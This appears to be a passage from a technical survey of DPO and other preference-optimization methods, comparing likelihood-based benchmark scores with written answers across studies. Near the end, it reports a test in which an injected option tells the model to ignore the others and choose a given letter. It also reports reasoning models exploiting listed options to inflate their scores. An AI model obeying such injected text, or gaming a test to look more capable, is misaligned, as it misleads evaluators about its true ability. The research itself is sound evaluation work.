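| Probability of A (best) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Probability of C (worst) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.199 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.860 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 51% | 78% |

Zhang and Ranganath report different values, with losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%, but Model 2 still has both the higher loss and the higher win rate. It has cut the probability of B by a factor of 500, so its log-ratios wrongly imply that annotators almost always prefer C to B. This error greatly raises the loss but hardly affects the win rate, because the model generates A 80% of the time.

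They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of DPO loss. Training directly for win rate is less reliable. In their experiments with Pythia 2.8B on HH, variants of that approach won from 34% to 70% of comparisons with the starting model, apparently because the optimization often went badly.

A model's limited flexibility can cause a similar conflict. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable number, in which raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO produces probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The average reward is 0.895, below the 1.0 from choosing at random. The model still orders the first and third responses correctly, so if the labels follow the true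 rewards, its ranking accuracy on the data is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

With ten comparisons of each kind, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 1.17. Ranking accuracy on those data would be only 67%, because the third response now outranks the first. A real language model has billions of parameters, so the example proves only that such a conflict is possible.

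Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO gives every token in a response equal weight, even though an early token affects everything the model writes after it. They cut off 1,000 pairs of responses at various points and had models complete them. Beginnings from the preferred responses led to better completions even when they were only a few tokens long, and the advantage grew more slowly as the beginnings became longer.

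They then trained models on pairs in which they had cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one. For the supervised Zephyr model, this raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%. DPO sums over tokens, so equal lengths also remove its length bias, which could account for part of the gain. SimPO already averages over tokens, and its win rate on the same model rose less, from 20.0% to 24.2%. The benefit was less clear for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a stronger starting model. With DPO, cutting the responses raised its length-adjusted win rate from 65.9% to 70.4% but lowered its raw win rate from 63.3% to 58.2%.

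### From preference pairs to exam questions

Exam options are shorter than the responses in these experiments, and they are ranked by correctness rather than preference. The difference in length matters for the finding that DPO rarely corrects a ranking, because two long responses can differ by tens or hundreds of nats, whereas "iron" led "magma" by only 1.2 in the first example about Earth's core. A shift far too small to reorder the VPN responses could change the answer to the Earth's core question. Preference training might therefore reorder exam options more often than preference pairs.

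The link between ranking and writing may also differ for exam questions, where any wording of the correct answer counts as correct and a judge's taste in style plays no part. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) comes closer to this setting by tracking both accuracy on the EleutherAI harness and win rate during preference training. It reports the win rate when harness accuracy peaks and the harness accuracy when win rate peaks, so readers can see how much they lose on one measure by choosing a model on the other.

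## Benchmark results before and after preference optimization

Papers on preference optimization often report leaderboard scores before and after training to show that the model has kept its general abilities. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, five of the six scores come from the likelihoods the model assigns to listed options, and only GSM8K tests what the model writes. Readers commonly take a rise in any of the six as a sign of better answers.

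### Scores on the six leaderboard tasks

Meng and colleagues tested models trained with nine methods, including DPO and SimPO. One starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. They sampled five responses from it for each prompt in UltraFeedback, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best response with the worst. Meta may already have used RLHF on this model, so the comparison could show the effect of further preference training.

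Two years later, Qu, Han and colleagues ran the same tasks on models they had trained themselves (*LSC-DPO*, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on chat dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Their paper proposes a DPO variant that adjusts $\beta$ during training, but the figures below are for ordinary DPO (percent, before → after).

| Task | Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Qu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B |
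|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.06 → 66.88 | 62.54 → 63.15 | 75.99 → 76.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.01 → 63.99 | 60.24 → 64.51 | 67.49 → 68.69 |
| HellaSwag | 78.57 → 80.78 | 81.30 → 83.14 | 80.17 → 81.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.66 → 59.01 | 45.50 → 53.12 | 53.87 → 57.39 |
| WinoGrande | 74.35 → 74.66 | 74.43 → 75.14 | 75.85 → 76.01 |
| GSM8K | 68.69 → 49.81 | 49.20 → 54.97 | 82.18 → 84.46 |

The rise from 61.01% to 63.99% on ARC-Challenge is a net gain of 35 correct answers out of 1,172. The same model's gain on WinoGrande is 4 questions out of 1,267, which could easily be chance. On GSM8K, the model answered 249 fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly. Its six-task average fell by only about one percentage point, from 66.89% to 65.86%, because gains on other tasks offset most of the loss in mathematics.

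The results for Meng and colleagues' other three starting models vary widely. For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, DPO raised TruthfulQA by 12.71 points and lowered GSM8K by 6.37. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, it raised TruthfulQA by 8.15 points and lowered GSM8K by 7.65. For Mistral 7B Instruct, four of the six leaderboard scores moved by less than 0.2 points and none by more than 1.8. Yet DPO raised that model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 26.8%, a change that someone who saw only the leaderboard scores would miss.

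### From a higher score to better answers

The usual inference from such a table has three steps:

1. The score rose after preference optimization.
2. The score shows which answers the model would give.
3. Therefore, the model now gives better answers.

The rise is well supported for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where scores went up in all six comparisons (four from Meng and colleagues, two from Qu and colleagues), and for TruthfulQA, where they went up in five.

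The claim that the score shows what the model would answer is much weaker, because it holds only under the conditions described earlier, such as high option coverage and a prompt like the one in actual use. Readers can't check this claim because the tables include neither coverage nor the models' written answers to the same questions. TruthfulQA's MC2 score is even weaker evidence of what the model would answer, because it can rise while the top-ranked answer to every question stays the same.

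A model that scores higher after preference optimization may have become more knowledgeable or truthful, but the score doesn't establish this. The score could also have risen because probability moved between option wordings, the prompt format interacted with training, or the training data resembled the test. Several of these causes could operate at once.

### Better knowledge or truthfulness

Meng and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as retained knowledge, the gains on ARC and HellaSwag as better reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, and the gains on TruthfulQA as greater truthfulness. They suggest that the preference data contain prompts similar to those in ARC and HellaSwag, along with examples that emphasize truthfulness.

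The best argument for their reading is that MMLU scores stayed flat while TruthfulQA scores rose a lot. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, so a model can do badly by repeating a popular falsehood even if it gives the right fact in other contexts. Training that rewards accurate responses could correct this without adding knowledge, and MMLU scores would then hardly change. The gains also appear in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, most of which won more comparisons on open-ended prompts.

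A win rate measures which response a judge prefers, and Shi and colleagues found that better open-ended answers can come with worse factual ones. Mistral 7B Instruct improved on AlpacaEval 2 but not on TruthfulQA, where it started at 66.81% and may have had less room to improve. Meng and colleagues found it hard to identify an overall pattern. They present their explanations as hypotheses and call for a more rigorous study.

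### Probability moving between option wordings

Across the six comparisons, the size of the change follows the scoring format, a pattern that neither paper discusses:

| Task | Text that the program scores | Range of changes (points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | single letters | −1.62 to +0.61 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande | the same words for both options | +0.16 to +0.71 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | full-text options of different lengths | +1.07 to +2.83 | +1.9 |
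| ARC-Challenge | full-text options of different lengths | +1.20 to +4.27 | +2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | full-text answers of different lengths | −0.10 to +12.71 | +6.5 |

Scores barely changed on the two tasks that compare texts of equal length. We would expect this if preference optimization mainly shifts log-probability by a similar amount per option or per byte, since such shifts cancel when options have equal length. When options are full texts of different lengths, the same shifts can change which option scores highest without changing the answers the model could give a user.

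The pattern is suggestive but not proof, because the tasks differ in much more than length. MMLU tests academic knowledge that chat data may not teach. HellaSwag's continuations resemble ordinary prose more than a bare letter does, so training on prose could produce a real improvement there. TruthfulQA uses a different kind of score. The six comparisons are also not independent, since they all use UltraFeedback prompts.

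Scores can also change when the scored texts are equal in length. When Meng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with IPO, its WinoGrande score fell from 75.77% to 72.22%. To isolate the effect of format, an experiment would have to keep the questions and models the same and change only how the options are scored.

A partial test of this kind exists, apparently by accident. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, evaluated the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. Both groups therefore measured the same two models, before and after DPO:

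| Task | Meng and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.88 → 64.31 | 63.78 → 63.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.15 → 64.42 | 56.16 → 61.67 |
| HellaSwag | 81.37 → 83.87 | 61.30 → 64.78 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.33 → 53.48 | 45.24 → 53.46 |
| WinoGrande | 75.77 → 76.32 | 76.18 → 77.05 |
| GSM8K | 46.32 → 38.67 | 47.50 → 52.50 |

The TruthfulQA scores agree to within a tenth of a point, but the HellaSwag scores differ by about 20 points for identical models. This is probably because Meng and colleagues followed the leaderboard and used normalized accuracy (acc_norm), while Pang and colleagues used unnormalized accuracy (acc). If so, DPO raised HellaSwag by 2.50 points under acc_norm and 3.48 under acc, and ARC-Challenge by 4.27 points under acc_norm and 5.51 under acc.

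This makes the simplest versions of the wording explanation less plausible. An equal loss for every option can't change acc, and an equal gain for every byte can't change acc_norm, so neither shift alone would raise both scores. Together they could, because each can favour longer options. But accuracy would then rise only if the correct option was the longer one on most of the questions whose result changed, and nobody has reported whether it was. Less regular shifts, such as a general gain for options that read like chat prose, could still affect either score.

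### Prompt format and the fall in maths scores

Meng and colleagues list a chat template mismatch as one possible cause of the drop in their models' GSM8K scores. Preference optimization could change how a model responds to the leaderboard's plain-text prompts without changing how it behaves in a chat window. The model might still solve the problem but write the solution in a form that the scoring program can't parse. The same mismatch could raise or lower a likelihood score, since every option's probability depends on the prompt.

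Repeated tests of the same models show that results depend heavily on the evaluation setup. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) retested Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version that Meng and colleagues had trained with SimPO and released. Meng and colleagues also ran both models on ZeroEval, a suite that tests chat models without giving them solved examples, normally by having them write out their reasoning and an answer.

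| Test | Who ran it | Before | After SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, leaderboard version | Meng and colleagues | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.04 |
| GSM8K, leaderboard version | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |
| GSM8K, ZeroEval | Meng and colleagues | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| MMLU, leaderboard version | Meng and colleagues | 67.06 | 66.51 | −0.55 |
| MMLU, leaderboard version | Liu and colleagues | 65.7 | 65.3 | −0.4 |
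| MMLU, ZeroEval | Meng and colleagues | 61.7 | 54.9 | −6.8 |

SimPO training appears to have lowered the model's GSM8K score by 5, 13 or 21 points, depending on the setup. A template mismatch might explain part of the difference between setups, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the drop was largest on the suite designed for chat models.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, better explains much of the loss. When Meng and colleagues halved it, the trained model scored 77.0% on ZeroEval's GSM8K and 62.3% on its MMLU, close to the original model's scores. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%, compared with 53.7% at the higher rate. They describe the losses at the higher rate as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases earlier abilities. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, kept its scores on both tests, and the learning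 rate made little difference.

The MMLU rows are the most relevant to likelihood scoring. On the leaderboard version, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters after five solved examples, the score fell by about half a point. On ZeroEval's version, which covers the same subject matter, it fell by 6.8 points. The two tests may differ in their questions as well as their format, so format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who relied on the leaderboard's MMLU score would have missed a substantial drop on a test closer to how people use chat models.

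Scores on written mathematics can rise, stay nearly flat or fall after preference optimization. Qu and colleagues found that GSM8K scores rose by 5.77 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.28 for Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues ran DPO on two models and found that Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.4%, while a fine-tuned Mistral 7B fell from 38.8% to 31.8%. These results rule out any general claim that likelihood scores rise while written answers get worse.

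Even for the same pair of models, the score can rise in one evaluation and fall in another. On the released Llama 3 8B checkpoints, Meng and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy fell 7.65 points after DPO, whereas Pang and colleagues found that it rose 5 points. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that they used a sample of 200 questions. If so, the rise amounts to 10 more correct answers. But sampling alone would rarely explain the gap between the two results, so differences in setup probably contributed.

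Qu and colleagues tested the released checkpoints under their own protocol and report "highly similar results", but they don't give the numbers. If they mean similar to the results for their own models, the released checkpoints' GSM8K scores also rose after DPO in that test.

### Judged writing on Arena-Hard

Qu and colleagues also report that on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, a supervised model scored 26.4% and its DPO-trained successor only 16.3%. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than two points either way. On the harder prompts of a newer version of the test, the scores were 9.2% and 2.3%. On their face, these results would be strong evidence of a mismatch between scores and writing.

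However, these are the released Llama 3 8B checkpoints from Meng and colleagues' study, not the models in Qu and colleagues' leaderboard table. Their TruthfulQA scores happen to be nearly the same, rising from 45.33% to 53.48% for the released checkpoints and from 45.50% to 53.12% in the table. For their own models, Qu and colleagues report better writing after DPO, with the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 6.8% to 19.2% for Llama 3 8B.

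Other groups found the opposite result on Arena-Hard with the same released checkpoints:

| Who ran the test | Judge | Supervised model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 20.4% |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 16.3% |

The three scores for the DPO model are fairly close, but the supervised model scored under 4% twice and 26.4% once. The choice of judge can't explain this gap, because two of the groups used GPT-4.1. Different generation settings, prompt templates or judging instructions might explain it, as might a mix-up of models. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation because they could no longer reproduce the original protocol. The result is therefore poor evidence that DPO made the model's writing worse while its TruthfulQA score improved.

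### Training pairs made from benchmark questions

Scores can also rise because the training data resemble the test. Meng and colleagues suggest that this similarity genuinely improves models on ARC and HellaSwag, but it could instead teach them the style of the correct options. The concern is most concrete for TruthfulQA because UltraFeedback includes prompts from that benchmark. Some later versions of the dataset leave them out.

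In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues turned benchmark questions, including some from ARC and HellaSwag, into preference pairs, with the correct option preferred and a wrong option rejected. On such a pair, the DPO loss directly increases the correct option's log-probability lead over the wrong one, which is the same lead that determines how the two options rank under unnormalized accuracy. With $\beta=0.1$, reducing the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.50 requires a lead 4.3 nats larger than in the reference model, so the correct option overtakes the wrong one if it started less than 4.3 nats behind.

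If the pairs come only from training questions, a higher score on separate test questions is legitimate and shows that the model has learned to rank that benchmark's options, and perhaps some science. But it is weak evidence that the model writes better answers, because the training and the test share the same format. The model could also learn regularities in the options themselves, as Chandak and colleagues' classifier did without seeing the questions.

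UltraFeedback pairs are mostly ordinary chat responses, so this direct connection doesn't explain the gains in the earlier tables. But it does mean that a rise on ARC after training on ARC pairs supports different conclusions than the same rise after chat training.

#### How DPOP holds up the preferred response

Pal and colleagues also changed the loss. They had noticed that DPO can make the preferred response less likely, particularly in mathematical pairs that differ by one token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Their version, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the gap. Let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, meaning how far each log-probability now lies above its value under the reference model. The loss that Pang and colleagues reproduce is then

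$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)]\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty increases by $\lambda$ for each nat of log-likelihood lost.

The earlier pair of responses started with log-probabilities of −40 and −42 nats. One run ended at −35 and −57 and the other at −60 and −82, and DPO gave both a loss of 0.13. Under DPOP with $\lambda=2$, the first run still has a loss of 0.13. In the second run, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 20 nats, so the penalty is 40, the bracket falls from 20 to −20, and the loss is 2.13, well above the starting value of 0.69.

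DPOP discourages likelihood displacement but doesn't rule it out. If the preferred response loses $d$ nats and the rejected one loses $e$, the bracket is

$$e-(1+\lambda)d$$

With $\lambda=2$, the loss still falls below its starting value if the rejected response loses more than three times as many nats as the preferred one. In the earlier gradient notation, once the penalty is active, a small step lowers the preferred response's probability only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2$, whereas the threshold without the penalty is $\|g_w\|^2$.

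For pairs made from exam options, the penalty supports both the correct option's probability and its lead over the wrong one, so the score is more likely to reflect something the model might write. Results on chat data were less encouraging. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with DPOP, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.53%, compared with 9.37% for DPO and 3.73% before preference training. Its raw win rate fell from 10.19% before preference training to 4.04%. Preventing displacement therefore doesn't ensure better writing, though this was a single setup with one judge.

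### Supervised loss terms as a remedy

A simpler way to protect the preferred response's likelihood is to add the ordinary supervised loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the preference loss. Unlike the DPOP penalty, this term keeps pushing that likelihood up even after it exceeds the reference model's.

Meng and colleagues tried this with SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Without the extra term, training lowered GSM8K from 68.69% to 55.65%. With it, the score was 64.06%, so the term prevented about two thirds of the loss. But adding the term also lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%, and TruthfulQA from 63.86% to 60.52%. The two versions had nearly the same six-task average (67.95% and 67.73%) despite their large differences on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2.

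Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO, a method with a built-in supervised loss, preserved mathematical performance better for the same reason. For a wider comparison, the table gives GSM8K scores in percent from Meng and colleagues (the first four columns of scores) and Qu and colleagues (the last two). CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF include a supervised term, while DPO and KTO don't.

| Method | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned |
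|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 | 49.20 | 82.18 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 | 54.97 | 84.46 |
| KTO | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 | 53.37 | 84.99 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 | 48.22 | 83.55 |
| ORPO | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 | 44.35 | 67.48 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 | 46.47 | 79.98 |
| RRHF | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 | not tested | not tested |

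For the three starting models that lost several points under DPO, the methods with a supervised term scored higher than DPO in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was RRHF on the fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which scored only 4.78%. For the other three starting models, where DPO did little or no harm, the methods with a supervised term scored lower than DPO in all ten cases. ORPO lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 82.18% to 67.48%.

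A supervised term seems to help when DPO alone would damage a model's mathematics and to hurt when it wouldn't. The methods differ in other ways too, so the table can't isolate the term's effect. The term may hurt because it trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which in UltraFeedback may contain worse mathematics than a strong model would write. Pang and colleagues found that supervised training on all of UltraFeedback's preferred responses produced a very weak chat model, with a length-adjusted win rate of 0.27%.

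MixDPO got better results by using the supervised loss selectively. It applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then supervised training to the 7,387 pairs with nearly equal ratings. This raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B to 14.42%, compared with 9.37% for DPO. Its GSM8K score was 54.0% instead of 52.5%, a difference of three questions if the sample had 200. For Mistral 7B, the GSM8K difference was larger, 38.5% against 30.5%, which put MixDPO level with the supervised model.

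## How to measure a preference-optimized model

A developer who has both checkpoints can collect option coverage and the answers the two models write to the same questions, neither of which is in the published tables.

### A procedure for comparing two checkpoints

The comparison needs the reference model, the model after preference optimization, and a fixed set of questions with full-text options. Each step tests a different explanation for a change in the score.

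1. Score every question by acc and acc_norm, and sample written answers after the same prompts. If the model has learned more about the subject, all three should improve. A gain per byte can change acc but not acc_norm, and a loss shared by all options can change acc_norm but not acc.
2. Compute option coverage before and after training. This tests whether the model has stopped opening its answers with the listed wordings. It needs no extra runs, because coverage is the sum of the probabilities that acc already uses.
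3. Split the questions by whether the correct option is shorter or longer than the average wrong option. Better knowledge should help in both groups, while a shift towards long options helps in one and hurts in the other.
4. Repeat the measurements with and without the chat template. If scores and written answers disagree in only one format, the prompt is the likely cause.
5. List the questions whose result flipped under acc, and check whether the written answers flipped too. This tests whether the change in score corresponds to a change that users would see.

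The second step matters because a scoring program returns a result even when the model is about to write something other than the answers being scored. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prompt that quotes an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, and allows only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one test with Qwen3-4B, an answer letter was the most probable first token on 118 of 120 prompts. The median combined probability of the five allowed replies was about $10^{-15}$, but a program could still turn their probabilities into a forecast.

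Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49. AUC is the chance that a case with a correct answer gets a higher score than a case with a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. What they call option mass, the total probability of the options' first tokens, rose from below one half to above one half on all nine models they tested.

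Low coverage doesn't prove that a score is useless, though. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence test in which a model judges its own answer "True" or "False". On MMLU, these two words had a median total probability of about $10^{-10}$ or less in each of the three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" alone had an AUC of 0.50, but comparing it with the probability of "False" raised the AUC to 0.66. On TriviaQA, the same change raised it from 0.47 to 0.86. The ratio of two very small probabilities can still be informative, which is why the procedure also needs written answers.

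The fourth step can uncover simple faults. The chat templates of Mistral 7B Instruct and Falcon 7B Instruct omitted a space before the reply, so the most probable next token was often a space. With Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token alone could not distinguish them. Guo and colleagues recommend inspecting the end of the finished prompt, the most probable next token, and the model's unrestricted continuation before using a score.

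*Sequent-Prover* (2026) illustrates the last step, a question-by-question comparison, using supervised and DPO-trained versions of models that write machine-checkable reasoning. With 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the supervised version solved another 8. DPO therefore hardly widened the range of problems the model could solve. Its more consistent benefit was greater reliability across repeated attempts.

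### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a developer applies the procedure to 100 two-option questions. The correct option is the longer one in 50 of them and the shorter one in the other 50. For each question, the developer samples 20 written answers and grades the most frequent one. All the numbers are invented:

| Measurement (before → after) | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
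| acc | 60 → 66 | 58 → 63 |
| acc, correct option longer | 24 → 34 | 23 → 32 |
| acc, correct option shorter | 36 → 32 | 35 → 31 |
| acc_norm | 65 → 65 | 63 → 64 |
| acc_norm, correct option longer | 33 → 36 | 32 → 36 |
| acc_norm, correct option shorter | 32 → 29 | 31 → 28 |
| Written accuracy | 70 → 71 | 72 → 73 |
| Average option coverage | 12% → 4% | 5% → 1% |

With the plain prompt, the individual questions changed as follows:

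| Result under acc | Questions | Writing became right | Writing became wrong | Writing right both times | Writing wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 12 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| right → wrong | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| unchanged | 82 | 2 | 1 | 56 | 23 |

The six-point rise in acc is weak evidence of improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, 18 flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time. The one-point rise in written accuracy is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to +6 points. The developer therefore can't conclude that written accuracy stayed the same, or even that it improved less than acc.

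The length split gives a clearer result. Eleven of the gains were on questions with a long correct option, and five of the losses were on questions with a short one, so 16 of the 18 flips went towards the longer option. Some imbalance is expected, because acc began with more errors on questions with long correct answers. But if the gains had fallen at random among the questions that were initially wrong, and the losses among those that were initially right, about 11 flips would have gone towards the longer option, and the chance of 16 or more would have been about 1%. Training very probably made acc favour long options more.

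The size of the gain depends on how often the benchmark's correct option is the longer one. Acc rose by 20 percentage points on questions where the correct option was longer and fell by 8 where it was shorter. On a benchmark with 30 questions where it is longer and 70 where it is shorter, the same changes would raise acc by only 0.4 points.

Normalized accuracy stayed at 65 overall, but it also rose on questions with long correct options and fell on the others. This fits the fall in coverage, since an equal drop in log-likelihood across all options favours the longer ones under acc_norm. The pattern is nearly the same with the chat template, so a template mismatch is unlikely to be the main explanation.

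Only two of the twelve gains under acc were on questions where the model's written answer also went from wrong to correct. On seven others, the model had already written the correct answer before training, so the gain reflects an ability it already had. The developer can report that most of the flips came without a matching change in written correctness. The developer needs more questions to find out whether written answers improved slightly. With 1,000 questions and the same rate of written flips, the 95% interval would be about ±1.6 points.

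### What likelihood scoring does well

Likelihood scores are still useful. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, uses them because they need no program to find the answer in the model's text and involve no random sampling. The same model, prompt and software settings should therefore give the same result. The paper also argues that the method reduces the influence of the options' order and phrasing. This is less convincing, because when Wang and colleagues reordered the options, first-token answers could be less stable than written ones.

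Likelihood scoring is also still useful for small models and early checkpoints that can't yet follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, from October 2026, examined which scoring choices give developers a useful signal during pretraining. It tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, at 11 points in training, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. It judged a setup good if the scores rose as training continued, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

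The probability of the correct option met these criteria far better than accuracy. When two setups differed only in the metric, answer probability won 93% of the comparisons and accuracy 6%, because accuracy doesn't improve until the correct option's probability overtakes the others. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer probability won 63% and accuracy 37%. As models grew, the win rate for full-text options also fell from 76% to 61%, while the rate for letter options rose from 20% to 38%.

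The choice of evaluation setup can determine which model looks best. Six of the Norwegian models ranked in largely reverse order under two setups. One used full-text options and unnormalized accuracy, while the other used letters and length-normalized answer probability. The setups also combined task scores differently. A developer using these scores to choose training data could have picked a different dataset depending on the setup.

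The advice to track answer probability doesn't apply to preference optimization, which can lower that probability without changing which option scores highest. The study's three criteria measure how steadily a score follows pretraining, and the study acknowledges that a setup can meet them all while measuring only a narrow ability.

The likelihoods of full statements can also be informative. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* turned each answer option into a statement and checked whether the correct one had the highest average log-probability per token. Across 95 models, small models often did better on this test than when asked to write an answer, while large models did much better when writing. Instruction tuning had little effect on the statement scores but greatly helped models answer prompts. In a smaller check on 51 models, standard option scoring improved with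 model size much as written answers did. That supports using option scoring to compare models of very different ability, but it doesn't show that the two methods agree on individual questions or on a change of a few points.

### What can go wrong with written answers

A program or a judge has to score a generated answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual exam benchmark, uses written answers partly because several commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. It lets the model reason and instructs it to put the chosen letter inside a tag. The paper acknowledges that the resulting score may reflect both regional knowledge and the ability to follow this instruction.

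Preference optimization could make a model better at formatting its answers without making it better at finding the right ones. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 that the scoring program can't read. After training, the counts are 77, 22 and 1. Accuracy has risen by seven points, but the share of readable answers that are right is 78% both times. A report should therefore count unreadable answers separately. It should also count refusals separately, because a refusal is neither a formatting error nor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

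Sampling adds noise, especially to a list of flips. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two samples from it will differ in correctness 42% of the time. A developer can measure this noise by sampling two sets of answers from the reference model and counting the flips between them. Always choosing the most probable next token removes the randomness but produces only one answer, which may not be the one users see most often.

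Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Generating twenty 300-token answers to each of 1,000 questions produces six million tokens per checkpoint, while scoring four options per question takes at most 4,000 runs of the model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reduces the computation by reusing stored answers. It also recommends grading them in several ways and documenting the sampling settings and extraction rules, so that nobody can pick the grader that favours a preferred model.

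Even correctly graded answers can overstate ability when the prompt lists the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without showing them the options before they reasoned. Models trained for reasoning were especially good at exploiting the options, for example by working backwards from them. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the options and grading with answer matching.

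### Designs that reduce the problem

Full-text options with the same number of tokens avoid the length effects, just as letter options do. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) used this design to test whether models can identify the numerical precision of their own weights. The options, such as "16-bit", have the same format and token length, and each option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Few benchmarks have options like these, but a developer can report a separate score for the questions whose options match in length. The design doesn't raise coverage, and one option may still be a more common phrase than another.

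Another remedy is to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "A", "a" and "A" after a space. Suppose training moves probability from "A" to "a", as in this invented example:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A scoring program that looks up only the probabilities of capital letters changes its answer from A to B after training. One that adds the probabilities of the capital and lowercase forms gets 0.55 for A and 0.32 for B after training, so its answer is still A. Adding the forms would handle the shift between "Yes" and "yes" that Razin and colleagues observed, but not a shift to "The answer is A", and it isn't practical for full-text options.

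Oostermeijer's Bayesian accuracy corrects for length. Cho and colleagues presented NPSQ, a question-shift score, at ICLR 2026; it is meant to correct for how predictable an option's wording is. NPSQ almost eliminated the effect of irrelevant greetings in full-text formats, but it protects letter scores less well. When Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option with an instruction to ignore the others and choose a particular letter, 27.47% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's predictions on MMLU went to that option under acc and 10.13% under NPSQ.

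NPSQ gave higher accuracy than acc with full-text options and lower accuracy when the prompt listed the options. Cho and colleagues explain that the options' wording misleads models more often in the first case and helps them more often in the second. NPSQ is therefore useful as an additional score for measuring how much the question contributes, but it is not a substitute for written answers.

### Log-probability margins as a measure of values and safety

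Researchers also use log-probabilities to infer a model's values. They write two responses that express opposing values and compare the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. The difference has the same weaknesses as the log-probability margin between two exam options.

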